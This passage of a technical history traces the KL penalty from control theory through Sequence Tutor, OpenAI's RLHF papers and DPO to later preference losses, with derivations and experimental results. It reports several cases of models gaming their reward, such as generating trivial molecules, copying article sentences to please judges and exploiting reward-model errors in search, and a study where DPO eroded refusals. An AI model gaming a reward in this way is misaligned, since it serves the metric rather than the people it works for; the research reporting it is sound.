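| Melodies starting on the key's home note | 0.9% | 28.8% | 28.7% | 0.0% |
| Notes outside the key | 0.1% | 1.0% | 0.6% | 28.7% |

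In 192 ratings of paired melodies, listeners significantly preferred all three trained models to the original, and preferred Q-learning and Ψ-learning to G-learning. Another network, trained on the music rules alone, chose notes to which the original gave an average probability of about 0.026, the same as for random choice among the 38 possible notes. This network had therefore lost nearly everything it had learned from songs.

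These results support anchoring to a pretrained model, but they provide little evidence about the exact control objective. Q-learning with a log prior leaves out the entropy term, yet listeners liked its melodies about as much as those from Ψ-learning, which includes it. Jaques and colleagues also chose c = 0.5 by ear, although Kappen's problem does not allow c to be chosen freely.

They then used Ψ-learning to generate drug-like molecules, written as strings of characters. The share of valid molecules rose from 30.3 to 35.8 percent. A penalty for molecules that are hard to synthesize fell from 2.77 to 1.79, and average logP, a measure of how a molecule divides between water and an oily solvent, rose from 2.07 to 4.21. But a broader score of drug-likeness fell from 0.678 to 0.417, because the model tended to generate simple molecules with many carbon atoms.

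The model had also exploited the reward, for example by repeatedly producing the one-letter molecule "N" or long chains of carbon. Jaques and colleagues fixed this by adding penalties to the reward. The prior did little to prevent carbon chains because the pretrained network already assigned carbon a very high probability.

### From music rules to human reactions

*Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog* (Jaques, Ghandeharioun et al., 2019) applied the same objective to chatbots. Most of the reward came from people's reactions: positive sentiment, laughter, longer replies and longer conversations. The rest came from the bot's own behaviour, such as asking questions. The training data were 14,232 pairs of user messages and bot replies, collected from more than 40 earlier chatbots.

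The new bots had to learn from this fixed set without holding any conversations during training. This is particularly hard for Q-learning because it chooses the action with the highest estimated value, and the estimates are least reliable for actions that rarely appear in the data. Unlike an agent that can explore, the chatbot could not discover that an action was overvalued by trying it. Jaques and colleagues therefore used the KL penalty to keep the chatbot close to realistic language, which the data were more likely to cover.

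Ninety crowdworkers gave 718 ratings on five seven-point scales. Bots trained with KL control and Ψ-learning averaged a combined 14.7 out of 35, compared with 11.9 for ordinary Q-learning on the same data. Without the KL penalty, the Q-learning bot asked a question on every turn and used the maximum of 30 tokens, often in sentences that made no sense.

In a less favourable comparison, reported in a footnote, the KL-control bots drew more positive reactions than the pretrained model, but people did not rate their quality any higher. The penalty therefore prevented reinforcement learning from doing much damage, while the reward brought only a modest benefit. Jaques and colleagues attributed the limited gain to rewards that did not fully capture what makes a conversation good.

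The 2019 paper again cites Todorov, Kappen, Rawlik and Ziebart. It also describes trust region policy optimization (TRPO), which limits how far each update moves a policy, as a well-known example of KL control. The paper therefore uses "KL control" for both a penalty for diverging from a fixed model and a limit on the size of each update.

### OpenAI adopts the penalty

Two months later, Ziegler and colleagues wrote that they were using a KL constraint "Following Jaques et al." and cited both papers. This is the strongest evidence of transmission, because they credited a source for a particular part of their method. They adopted the objective but none of the three algorithms from *Sequence Tutor*. They trained with PPO, so they did not need to learn Ψ or G.

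Ziegler and colleagues, who included Paul Christiano, also changed the source of the reward to human comparisons. Jaques and colleagues had argued that asking people for explicit feedback would not scale, and gave as an example a 2017 method by Christiano and co-workers for learning from such comparisons. After the model was trained with 5,000 comparisons, judges preferred its continuations to the original model's for 88 percent of prompts in the sentiment task and 86 percent in the task of writing vivid descriptions.

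Training runs with the same β could end at quite different KL divergences, which made them hard to compare. Ziegler and colleagues therefore sometimes adjusted β after each batch:

$$\beta_{\text{new}} = \beta_{\text{old}}\left(1 + \frac{1}{10}\,\mathrm{clip}\left(\frac{D}{D_0} - 1,\,-0.2,\,0.2\right)\right),$$

where D is the KL measured on the batch, $D_0$ is the target, and the clip keeps the relative error between −0.2 and 0.2. If the target is 10 and the measured KL is 15, the relative error is 0.5, which the formula caps at 0.2, so β rises by 2 percent. Ziegler and colleagues used targets of 10 for sentiment and 6 for descriptions. They called this a proportional controller, a standard device in engineering, but it regulates training and has no counterpart in Todorov's or Kappen's derivation. REPS, which limits the KL, is more similar, but they did not cite it.

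To compare PPO with the exact optimum, they used a 124-million-parameter model and estimated the optimum by weighting samples from the reference model by exp(reward/β). After two million training samples, the PPO policies earned clearly less reward than the estimated optimum at the same KL, although longer training closed most of the gap. At large KL divergences, they could not generate enough samples to estimate the optimum. They stated the formula for the optimum without citing a source, so they may have derived it themselves or considered it common knowledge.

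Ziegler and colleagues gave three purposes for the penalty, and their samples most clearly show one of them, keeping the text coherent. One sample produced without a penalty consisted of phrases such as "easily easily easily!" But the penalty did not ensure that the text was good. After a coding error reversed the reward, the model stayed fluent but wrote sexually explicit continuations, which the judges had been told to rate very low. In summarization, judges tended to reward copying, and the model trained on 60,000 judgments copied whole sentences from news articles 98 percent of the time.

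In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) included the penalty "as previously done in" the 2019 dialogue paper. They cited *Sequence Tutor* only in a list of work that used reinforcement learning to optimize automatic measures. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, which introduced InstructGPT, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) wrote that they were following Stiennon and colleagues. They cited the dialogue paper as an example of learning from human feedback, but not in connection with the penalty.

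The credit to control theory may have faded partly because the same people wrote several of these papers. Six of the 2020 paper's nine authors had worked on the 2019 OpenAI paper, and Jeff Wu and Paul Christiano worked on all three. It was natural for them to cite their own latest description of the method.

### DPO's two lines of credit

Rafailov et al. cited *Sequence Tutor* and a 2020 dialogue paper by Jaques et al. for the objective. For its solution, they cited Peters and Schaal's reward-weighted regression, AWR by Peng et al., a 2022 paper on distribution matching by Korbak et al., and a 2023 paper by Go et al. that extended this approach to other divergences. They used control as inference, citing Levine's tutorial, to explain why PPO training can be unstable. They did not cite Todorov, Kappen, Rawlik or Ziebart.

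These four citations for the optimum differ in how closely they match the result. AWR contains the formula almost directly, but Peters and Schaal's algorithm has no explicit KL limit, so that citation is more an acknowledgment of a family of methods than a source for the formula.

The DPO paper's contribution statement is unusual in describing how the project developed. Archit Sharma "initiated the discussion on using weighted regression methods as an alternative to PPO" and wrote the first analysis connecting DPO with these methods. In discussions with Eric Mitchell, Rafael Rafailov proposed using autoregressive reward models, which score a response token by token. Rafailov also derived the DPO objective. The team was therefore considering reward-weighted regression during the project, but it is unclear from the statement whether the derivation began from that or from the idea about reward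 models.

The table compares the sources each group of authors used. "Control and entropy sources" means work by Todorov, Kappen, Rawlik or Ziebart, and "Peters" means Jan Peters's work on policy search.

| Paper | Source credited for the penalty or objective | Control and entropy sources | Peters | Christiano (2017) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jaques and colleagues, 2017 | KL control | All four | REPS | No |
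| Jaques and colleagues, 2019 | KL control | All four | REPS | Yes |
| Ziegler and colleagues, 2019 | Jaques, 2017 and 2019 | None | None | Yes |
| Stiennon and colleagues, 2020 | Jaques, 2019 | None | None | Yes |
| Ouyang and colleagues, 2022 | Stiennon, 2020 | None in the related-work or method sections | None in those sections | Yes |
| Rafailov and colleagues, 2023 | Jaques, 2017 and 2020 | None | Reward-weighted regression | Yes |

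Direct citations of control theory stop in 2019, when the method moved to OpenAI, but indirect links remain. DPO cites *Sequence Tutor*, which cites Todorov. InstructGPT cites the 2020 summarization paper, which cites the 2019 dialogue paper, which in turn cites Todorov.

### How the reasons for the penalty changed

None of these papers justified the KL penalty as a cost of effort, its main physical meaning in control. That meaning no longer applied once the prior was a trained network. Jaques and colleagues wanted to preserve what the network had learned from data and keep its output varied. They also warned that hand-written rewards often could not be fully trusted. This concern predates the learned reward models of RLHF, which made it more pressing.

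In 2019 the dialogue paper also used KL regularization to keep the model from overvaluing actions when it learned from a fixed dataset. That purpose was mostly absent from the OpenAI papers because PPO trains on fresh samples from the current model. A related problem remained, because the reward model had learned from a limited set of responses and could misjudge new ones.

Stiennon and colleagues kept two of the three purposes Ziegler and colleagues gave for the penalty. It was meant to encourage exploration and prevent collapse to a single kind of answer, and to keep summaries similar to those the reward model had seen. They did not list the third purpose, coherence, perhaps because their labelers judged the whole summary, whereas the judges in the earlier style tasks had rated only style. They set β to 0.05 in their main runs. This can't be compared directly with the 0.5 used for melodies,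 because β has the same units as the reward and the two rewards had different scales.

Ouyang and colleagues gave only one reason, to reduce overoptimization of the reward model. Preserving what the model had learned from data, the original purpose in 2017, became the job of another term. Training with the KL penalty alone made InstructGPT worse than GPT-3 on some standard language tests, including reading comprehension and translation. To counter this, they added a reward for giving high probability to text from the original training data:

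$$\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_{\text{pretrain}}}\left[\log \pi(x)\right].$$

Maximizing this term minimizes a forward KL from the pretraining data to the model. InstructGPT therefore penalizes both a reverse KL to the supervised model and a forward KL to the pretraining data. The extra term greatly reduced the performance drops on the tests, but did not eliminate them, and it did not lower labelers' preference for the model.

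Rafailov and colleagues again gave diversity as a reason for the KL penalty. They wrote that the penalty keeps the model where the reward model is accurate and prevents it from collapsing to single high-reward answers. The equation hardly changed between 2017 and 2023, but the reasons given for the penalty changed with the source of the reward and the failures each group had encountered.

### People and teaching

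Ideas also reached *Sequence Tutor* through conversations with other researchers. In the acknowledgments, Jaques and colleagues thanked Sergey Levine, Greg Wayne and Timothy Lillicrap for discussions about reinforcement learning and stochastic optimal control. Shixiang Gu, a co-author of both Jaques papers, had published a method for continuous Q-learning with Levine and Lillicrap in 2016.

Levine also connects the control literature to DPO. He co-wrote AWR and wrote the tutorial on control as inference, both of which Rafailov and colleagues cited. Chelsea Finn, one of DPO's senior authors, had been his doctoral student at Berkeley. The suggested readings for his Berkeley course on deep reinforcement learning include papers by Todorov, Kappen and Ziebart. Someone with this training could know the exponential solution well and see no need to cite the control papers for it. These connections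 make influence plausible, but they don't prove that a particular person used a particular paper.

### Rival ancestors

Trust-region methods are the most obvious alternative source of the KL term. John Schulman, the lead author of TRPO and PPO, also co-wrote the InstructGPT paper. The original PPO paper included a version that adjusted a KL coefficient to keep the KL divergence of each update near a target. Ziegler and colleagues adjusted β in much the same way and may well have borrowed the idea from that paper, but they named Jaques as the source of the penalty for moving away from the original language model. RLHF seems to have taken its optimizer from trust-region methods and its fixed reference model from KL control.

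Christiano's 2017 work is the strongest candidate for the source of the reward, the other half of the objective. Ouyang and colleagues described RLHF as a technique first developed for simulated robots and Atari games, and cited Christiano's work as its origin. Ziegler and colleagues also followed that work when they asked people to choose between responses. Someone tracing the history of learning from human feedback would reasonably start with the 2017 work and might never come across Todorov.

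A third line of work came from machine translation and summarization. From 2015, researchers used reinforcement learning to train text generators on automatic scores such as BLEU, which compares a translation with human ones. Jaques and colleagues described several of these methods as starting from a network trained on data and then overwriting what it had learned, because their developers assumed that the reward fully specified the task. By this account, translation research already treated words as actions but lacked a lasting penalty for moving away from the pretrained network.

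Translation research also used an exponential target. Reward augmented maximum likelihood, a 2016 method, trained a translation model on variants of the correct answer. *Sequence Tutor* describes it as minimizing a KL divergence between the model and a distribution based on exponentiated rewards. A researcher could therefore have learned about exponential reweighting from language work without reading any control theory.

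Rafailov and colleagues described RLHF as bringing together two bodies of work, one on training language models by reinforcement learning and one on learning from human preferences. This is a fair account of where the tasks and data came from, but it leaves out the origin of the KL penalty, which they credited separately to Jaques and co-workers.

### What citations cannot prove

The documents establish that the penalty passed from KL control through Jaques and co-workers to OpenAI, but they do not show how much control theory passed with it. Ziegler and colleagues do not cite the control literature. They could have taken the penalty as a practical device from the two Jaques papers without looking up Todorov or Kappen, or they could equally have known the control literature and cited only the closest example.

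The exact optimum is harder to trace than the penalty, since anyone with the objective can derive it in a few lines. DPO's four citations may be to works that helped with the derivation, works found afterwards, or some of each. A bibliography does not show when a researcher read each item or what they already knew, but drafts, emails or interviews could help settle the question.

We also can't determine from citations whether RLHF would have had a KL penalty without control theory. In Ziegler and colleagues' experiments, reinforcement learning without the penalty produced gibberish, so they would have needed some remedy. Their language models already assigned a probability to every response, so the log-ratio of two models was easy to compute and an obvious candidate for a penalty.

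## How direct preference optimization uses the inherited formula

In control theory and robot learning, the tilted distribution served as a target because it described the best policy for a given reward. DPO uses the same formula in reverse, to identify a reward for which a given language model would be optimal. This let Rafailov and colleagues fit a reward to human comparisons by training the language model itself.

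### From policy to reward

The derivation starts from the tilted distribution, $\pi^* = \pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta}/Z$. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x).$$

The log-ratio is easy to compute for any response, but Z is a sum over every possible response. Z depends only on the prompt, however, and the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between the rewards of two responses to the same prompt. If $y_w$ is the response a person preferred and $y_l$ is the other one, β log Z appears in both rewards and cancels. Writing $\rho^*(y)$ for the log-ratio of a response, this leaves

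$$p(y_w \text{ preferred to } y_l) = \sigma\left(\beta\left[\rho^*(y_w) - \rho^*(y_l)\right]\right),$$

where σ is the logistic function. Nobody knows π*, so DPO puts the model in training, $\pi_\theta$, in its place and looks for the parameters that make the recorded choices most likely. With $\rho(y) = \log(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x))$, the loss is

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\left[\rho(y_w) - \rho(y_l)\right]\right)\right].$$

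The DPO loss is the loss used to train a reward model in RLHF, with a log-ratio in place of the reward model's score. Computing it takes the log-probabilities of two recorded responses under two models, so training does not require generating text.

In the three-response example at β = 1, the log-ratios of A, B and C under the tilted distribution are −0.869, 0.131 and 2.131. Each is the response's reward minus log Z, where log Z is 0.869. The log-ratios of C and A differ by 3, their reward difference, so the formula recovers the 95 percent preference for C over A. At β = 0.5, these two log-ratios differ by 6, and multiplying by β gives 3 again. The same comparisons therefore lead to a policy further from the reference when β is smaller, as in RLHF.

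The gradient of the loss shows what each comparison does to the model:

$$\nabla L_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sigma\left(\beta\left[\rho(y_l) - \rho(y_w)\right]\right)\left(\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x) - \nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\right)\right].$$

A training step raises the log-probability of the preferred response relative to the other. Each pair's step is weighted by the probability that the current model assigns to the opposite choice, so pairs that the model orders wrongly count most. Every pair starts with a weight of 0.5 because the model starts identical to the reference. At the optimum for C and A, the 95.3 percent of comparisons that C wins have a weight of 0.047 each, and the 4.7 percent that A wins have a weight of 0.953 each. Their effects cancel, so training stops at a reward difference of 3. When Rafailov and colleagues tried a simpler loss without this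 weight, the model's summaries of forum posts degenerated into the word "when", repeated dozens of times.

DPO inherited most of these steps. The tilted optimum came from control and policy search, and the logistic model of choice and its maximum-likelihood loss came from the statistics of paired comparisons, by way of RLHF's reward models. Solving for the reward also had a precedent, since Todorov had inferred a controller's costs from the log-ratio between its controlled and passive behaviour. DPO's new step was to substitute the resulting expression for the reward into a model of preferences. This makes the language model its own reward model and removes Z, which had made the formula hard to use.

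### Which rewards a language model can represent

Rafailov and colleagues proved that DPO loses no relevant generality by writing the reward as a log-ratio. They put two rewards in the same class if their difference depends only on the prompt. All the rewards in a class imply the same Bradley-Terry probabilities and the same tilted distribution, so it is enough that every class contains a reward that can be written as a log-ratio.

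The theorem assumes that β is positive and that the reference model gives every response to every prompt a probability above zero. Each class then contains exactly one reward of the form $\beta\log(\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x))$. Subtracting β log Z from any reward in the class gives this reward. It is unique because if two rewards of this form in the same class, with policies π and π′, differ by f(x), then $\pi' = \pi\,e^{f(x)/\beta}$. Both policies sum to one over all responses, so $e^{f(x)/\beta}$ must equal one and f(x) must be zero. In the example, the rewards 0, 1 and 3 belong to the same class as −0.869, 0.131 and 2.131, and the second set is the one with Z equal to one.

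The theorem shows that a suitable policy exists, but not that training will find it. Finding it also requires that the network be flexible enough, that choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, and that the comparisons include the relevant responses. A language model formally satisfies the condition on the reference because it gives every token some probability. However, Raheja and Pochhi point out that the log-ratio is poorly calibrated where the reference probability is very small. They also note that DPO enforces the KL constraint only at the exact optimum, whereas PPO-based RLHF applies the penalty at every step of training.

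### The 2023 experiments

Rafailov and colleagues first tested DPO on a task with a known reward. A version of GPT-2 continued film reviews from their first few words, and a sentiment classifier supplied both the true reward and the preferences. For each of 25,000 openings, the model wrote four continuations, which gave six pairs. Across 22 training runs with different methods and settings, DPO reached the highest reward at every level of KL divergence from the reference model. It even outperformed a version of PPO trained directly on the classifier's scores.

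DPO and PPO have the same optimum in theory, so this result concerns how closely each algorithm approaches it. It agrees with Ziegler and colleagues' earlier finding that PPO obtained less reward than the estimated optimum at the same KL. Both experiments used small models and short texts.

The second task was to summarize Reddit posts with GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model. In comparisons judged by GPT-4, DPO's summaries beat human-written ones about 61 percent of the time and PPO's did so about 57 percent of the time, each at its best sampling temperature (a setting for how randomly the model picks tokens, unrelated to β). PPO's results fell sharply at higher temperatures, while DPO's were more stable. Human judges preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's 58 percent of the time, though they agreed with one another on only 65 percent of these comparisons. On news articles, which neither model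 had trained on, DPO won 36 percent of comparisons with the reference summaries and PPO won 26 percent.

For dialogue, the comparison with PPO was weaker. Rafailov and colleagues could not get a publicly available PPO model to perform better than the base model, so they used best-of-128 sampling as a rough substitute for PPO. DPO did about as well as best-of-128 with far less computation per answer. The 2023 results were good evidence that DPO was simpler than PPO and competitive with it on models of up to six billion parameters.

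### Logits as a soft Q-function

DPO's derivation treats a whole response as one action, although a language model chooses one token at a time. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, derived the same loss token by token from the soft Bellman equations. If s is a prefix, a the next token and s′ the resulting prefix, the optimal policy satisfies

$$\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)} = r(s,a) + V(s') - V(s).$$

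Adding this up over a response cancels all the intermediate values, leaving the total reward minus the value of the prompt. The prompt's value is β log Z, which cancels between two responses to the same prompt, as before.

The derivation also gives a new interpretation of the model's logits, the numbers it computes for every possible next token and then exponentiates and normalizes to get probabilities. The optimal soft policy is computed from Q/β in the same way, so the logits multiplied by β are an optimal soft Q-function for some reward, up to a constant for each prefix. This Q-function includes β times the reference model's log-probability as part of the reward. Any language model's logits can be interpreted this way, even if its weights are random, so the reward need not be sensible. Preference training connects the reward to human judgments.

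Treating logits this way is older than DPO. *From Credit Assignment to Entropy Regularization* (2018) matched token-by-token targets for predicting sequences to an optimal soft Q-function. *From r to Q* credits a 2022 method by Garg and co-workers with first using the mapping between rewards and Q-functions in inverse reinforcement learning. It also calls the tilted optimum "well-known" and cites Ziebart and Levine for it, so it acknowledges the influence of maximum-entropy reinforcement learning more explicitly than the 2023 DPO paper does.

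Each token's log-ratio measures how much that token improved or worsened the response's prospects. With β = 1, the log-ratios in the token tree from the control derivation are as follows.

| Step | Log-ratio |
|---|---|
| Prompt to a | −0.496 |
| Prompt to b | 2.131 |
| a to A | −0.373 |
| a to B | 0.627 |
| b to C | 0 |

The reward of 3 arrives only when response C is complete, but token b, rather than the last token, gets the whole positive log-ratio. Once the model has written b, C is certain, so the last token doesn't affect which response the model produces.

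These numbers don't measure people's opinions of individual tokens. Suppose the reward of 3 came immediately after token b instead of at the end. Every response would keep the same total reward, so the comparisons between whole responses, the optimal policy and the log-ratios would not change. More generally, adding a function of the new prefix to each token's reward and subtracting the same function of the old prefix leaves the optimal policy unchanged. With limited data, how the log-ratio is split between tokens also depends on how the network generalizes.

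The experimental evidence for token-level credit was qualitative. Rafailov and Hejna's team took a correct summary of a post about a job offer and inserted a wrong salary and a wrong job level. The log-ratios of a DPO-trained model changed noticeably at both errors and little elsewhere. The team described this as an early sign and called for larger studies.

A second experiment used beam search, which keeps several of the most likely partial responses at each step instead of one. If the logits contain future value, searching for likely text under a DPO model should also find text with high reward. On 256 test prompts, keeping five candidates raised the win rate by 10 to 15 percent over ordinary generation. Keeping more made the summaries much longer and lowered the win rate, perhaps because the search was exploiting errors in the learned reward.

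### Why both probabilities can fall

DPO's loss depends on the difference between the log-ratios of the preferred and rejected responses, so it can fall while both responses become less likely. Suppose the data contain only comparisons in which B beats A, and training changes the probabilities of A, B and C from 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05 to 0.20, 0.15 and 0.65. At β = 1 the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.39, even though B has become less likely. The probability that A and B lost has gone to C, which is not in the data and could be gibberish without changing the loss.

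Sometimes a response that wins a comparison should still become less likely. At β = 0.5, the exact optimum lowers the probability of A from 0.70 to 0.031 and that of B from 0.25 to 0.081. B falls even though it is better than A, because it is much worse than C. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes the general rule that a gradient step raises a response's probability if the response wins more often than the current model implies it should.

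*From r to Q* explains why the fall is so common in practice. For samples from the reference model, the average log-ratio is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right] = -\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta),$$

which starts at zero and becomes negative as soon as the model changes. It is −0.469 at the β = 1 optimum of the example. Developers often make the reference model by fine-tuning on the preferred responses, which then resemble samples from it, so their average log-probability has to fall too. In the paper's summarization runs, the decline appeared with this fine-tuning, and without it the preferred responses' log-ratios stayed above zero.

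This argument does not determine where the lost probability goes. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) found that it can go to responses with the opposite meaning. They trained models on a single prompt with one-word answers. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and "Yes" was among the words that gained the most probability.

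Their explanation is geometric. A language model has a vector for every token, and a token's logit measures how well that vector lines up with the model's internal vector for the context. Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" moves the context vector in the direction of the "No" vector minus the "Never" vector. The subtraction cancels what the two words share, such as negation. The movement may therefore raise the logit of "No" only a little, and raise it more for an unrelated token whose vector points in that direction.

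The same effect damaged safety training. Razin and colleagues tried to use DPO to make two chat models refuse harmful requests more often, but the refusal rate fell from 74.4 to 33.4 percent for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5 to 54.8 percent for Gemma-2B-IT. Both models already refused most requests, so for more than 70 percent of the prompts, the preferred and rejected responses were both refusals. Training the models to prefer one refusal over another shifted probability toward complying with the request.

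From their analysis, Razin and colleagues derived a similarity score based on the model's internal vectors for the two responses. On subsets of 512 pairs from a standard dataset, the score correctly ranked how far the probability of the preferred responses would fall, while the number of edits between the two texts did not. Training on only the 5 percent of safety pairs with the lowest scores prevented the loss of refusals. Adding a supervised loss on the preferred responses also prevented it, but worked less well. *DPO-Shift* (2025) reports the same fall in probability on test data and notes that common datasets tend to contain similar pairs, because several language models answer the same prompt. Razin and colleagues think the fall is often harmless in general instruction following, since DPO has often improved performance there.

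### Losses without a reference model

Pairwise training does not need the tilted distribution. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) describes SLiC-HF and RRHF, two methods that appeared at about the same time as DPO. Both raise the likelihood of better responses above that of worse ones, add a supervised loss, and use no reference model in the loss. The later reference-free methods resemble these ranking losses more than they resemble KL control.

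Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024), in *ORPO*, started from a weakness of supervised fine-tuning. When they trained a small model only on preferred responses, the rejected responses became more likely as well, because the two had much in common. ORPO adds a penalty for this to ordinary fine-tuning:

$$L_{\text{ORPO}} = \mathbb{E}\left[-\log P_\theta(y_w) - \lambda\log\sigma\left(\log\frac{P_\theta(y_w)/(1-P_\theta(y_w))}{P_\theta(y_l)/(1-P_\theta(y_l))}\right)\right].$$

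P is the geometric mean of the response's token probabilities, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. ORPO replaces supervised fine-tuning and preference optimization with a single stage of training. The first term of its loss amounts to a forward KL from the data, so it keeps the model near the preferred responses rather than near a fixed model.

A seven-billion-parameter Mistral model trained with ORPO won 12.2 percent of comparisons with GPT-4 on AlpacaEval 2, an automated test of instruction following. Zephyr β, a DPO-trained version of the same base model, won 11.0 percent. When Hong and colleagues trained Llama-2 with DPO themselves, it produced text that they could not evaluate. Their experiments are therefore better evidence that ORPO works than that it beats well-tuned DPO.

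Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, objected to a mismatch in DPO. DPO trains a log-ratio to the reference, but a deployed model generates text from its own probabilities alone. Among the training pairs that DPO's log-ratios ordered correctly, almost half had a preferred response with a lower average log-probability per token than the rejected one. SimPO therefore uses this average, $\ell(y) = \log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/|y|$, as the basis of its reward:

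$$L_{\text{SimPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\left[\ell(y_w) - \ell(y_l)\right] - \gamma\right)\right],$$

where |y| is the number of tokens and γ is a margin by which the preferred response should win. Here β only scales the reward and is no longer the price of leaving a reference model.

When two responses have the same length and γ is zero, SimPO is equivalent to DPO with a uniform reference and a temperature of β/|y|, because the reference terms are equal and cancel. SimPO therefore drops the assumption that the reference model's preferences should influence the optimum. In the three-response example at a temperature of 1, this change alone raises C's optimal probability from 0.421 to 0.844. The margin γ moves the result further from the Bradley-Terry model. With γ = 1, comparisons that imply a reward difference of 3 would produce a fitted difference of about 3.96.

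SimPO beat DPO by up to 6.4 percentage points on AlpacaEval 2, after a correction for response length. Dividing by length was essential because without it the model wrote long, repetitive answers. Training still begins from a fine-tuned model, and in practice small learning rates keep the trained model fairly close to that starting point. Meng and colleagues warned that without an explicit penalty, a model could in principle reach a low loss and still degenerate.

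### Single labels instead of pairs

Users of a deployed system often mark one answer as good or bad, and there is no second answer to compare it with. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, designed a loss for such labels. They based it on prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people judge gains and losses relative to a reference point. KTO keeps DPO's log-ratio, $\rho(y)$, and compares it with $z_0$, the reverse KL from the trained model to the reference model:

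$$L_{\text{KTO}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\lambda_y - v(y)\right], \qquad v(y) = \begin{cases}\lambda_D\,\sigma\left(\beta(\rho(y)-z_0)\right) & \text{if } y \text{ is good}\\ \lambda_U\,\sigma\left(\beta(z_0-\rho(y))\right) & \text{if } y \text{ is bad.}\end{cases}$$

The weights $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ set how much good and bad examples count, and $\lambda_y$ is whichever applies to y.

With a single response, nothing cancels Z in the way that a second response does in DPO. The KL term can do the job. For the tilted distribution, β times the log-ratio is the reward minus β log Z, and β times the KL is the average reward minus β log Z. Subtracting one from the other gives

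$$\beta\left(\rho(y) - z_0\right) = r(y) - \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[r].$$

KTO would therefore score a response from an optimal model by subtracting that model's average reward from the response's reward, much as AWR subtracts a baseline. At β = 1, the scores of A, B and C are −1.55, −0.55 and 1.45.

KTO does not use the Bradley-Terry model, and its optimum is not generally the tilted distribution. Its loss uses a logistic function that is nearly flat at both ends, so examples that the model gets badly wrong have little effect on training, whereas DPO gives the most weight to pairs that the model ranks badly wrong. KTO's weighting could help if the worst errors are mislabelled examples, but could hurt if they are hard cases that the model needs to learn.

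On models with 1 to 30 billion parameters, Ethayarajh and colleagues found that KTO matched or exceeded DPO, even when they trained KTO on DPO's pairs split into separately labelled examples. KTO still matched DPO after they removed up to 90 percent of the good examples. Meng and colleagues, however, found that KTO scored lower than DPO on length-corrected AlpacaEval 2 in all four of their settings. Ethayarajh and colleagues themselves concluded that no single loss is best everywhere.

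| Method | Score for a response | Data | Inherited assumption it abandons |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | β × log-ratio to the reference | Pairs | None of those below |
| ORPO | Log-odds of the average token likelihood | Pairs | A fixed reference model |
| SimPO | β × average log-probability per token | Pairs | A fixed reference model |
| KTO | β × (log-ratio − KL) | Good or bad labels | The Bradley-Terry model |

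### Direct methods in 2025 and 2026

By March 2025 there were so many variants that Liu and colleagues classified them by four criteria: the data, whether training is offline or online, the constraint on the model, and properties such as response length. Researchers had also applied the methods beyond chat. *MDPO* (2025) builds on SimPO to train mathematical reasoning, and *MR-Align* (2025) adapts KTO to make reasoning models more factual.

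DPO's derivation makes every trained policy a reward model as well, with the log-ratio as its reward. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) examines why such a model can perform poorly. The 2023 theorem guarantees that the log-ratio can represent the right reward in principle, but a log-ratio learned from a finite set of comparisons can still generalize badly.

DPO's fixed dataset was another limitation, and some newer versions restore parts of the RLHF pipeline that the original removed. Raheja and Pochhi's 2026 survey describes iterative DPO, which samples new responses from the current model, collects new preferences and trains again. If each round uses the latest model as its reference, iteration constrains the model less tightly to the original, as in the trust-region methods from robot learning. The survey also describes HyPO, a hybrid that applies the DPO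 loss to recorded pairs and adds an explicit KL penalty measured on new samples.

Practical advice on whether to keep the reference model now depends partly on memory. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) estimates that omitting it, as SimPO does, saves 70 to 140 gigabytes for a model with 70 billion parameters, but warns that SimPO can be less stable than DPO in aggressive training. The guide also lists as an advantage that SimPO has no reference to become outdated. Under the KL-regularized objective, however, the reference is supposed to stay fixed, because it determines the policy that training should reach.

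Tan and Hong (2025), in *A Theoretical Lens for RL-Tuned Language Models via Energy-Based Models*, stress that the formula for the tilted optimum follows from the objective, not from any particular algorithm. Replacing DPO with PPO or GRPO therefore leaves the target distribution unchanged if the reward, reference model and KL penalty stay the same. SimPO keeps DPO's preference pairs and logistic loss but has a different target distribution.

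## Arguments over whether alignment training is Bayesian inference

Several algorithms can aim at the same tilted distribution, so reinforcement learning may be a poor description of what they have in common. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) argue in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that RLHF updates a prior on evidence, and that reinforcement learning is just one way to carry out the update. They take their mathematics from control as inference, and also ask whether reinforcement learning is an adequate framework for aligning language models.

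### From reward maximization to a posterior

Korbak, Perez and Buckley start with training that has no KL penalty. A policy that maximizes expected reward puts all its probability on the response with the highest reward, or on several responses if they tie. In the three-response example, it always produces C. They call this distribution collapse. Better exploration would not prevent it, because always producing C is the correct solution to the problem. A perfect reward would not prevent it either. Even if C really is the best response, people would not want a model that can write nothing else.

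Korbak, Perez and Buckley argue that a full distribution over outputs is useful even when someone wants only the best translation, because the model can show how uncertain it is. A program can also sample several outputs and combine them, which often works better than taking the single most likely output.

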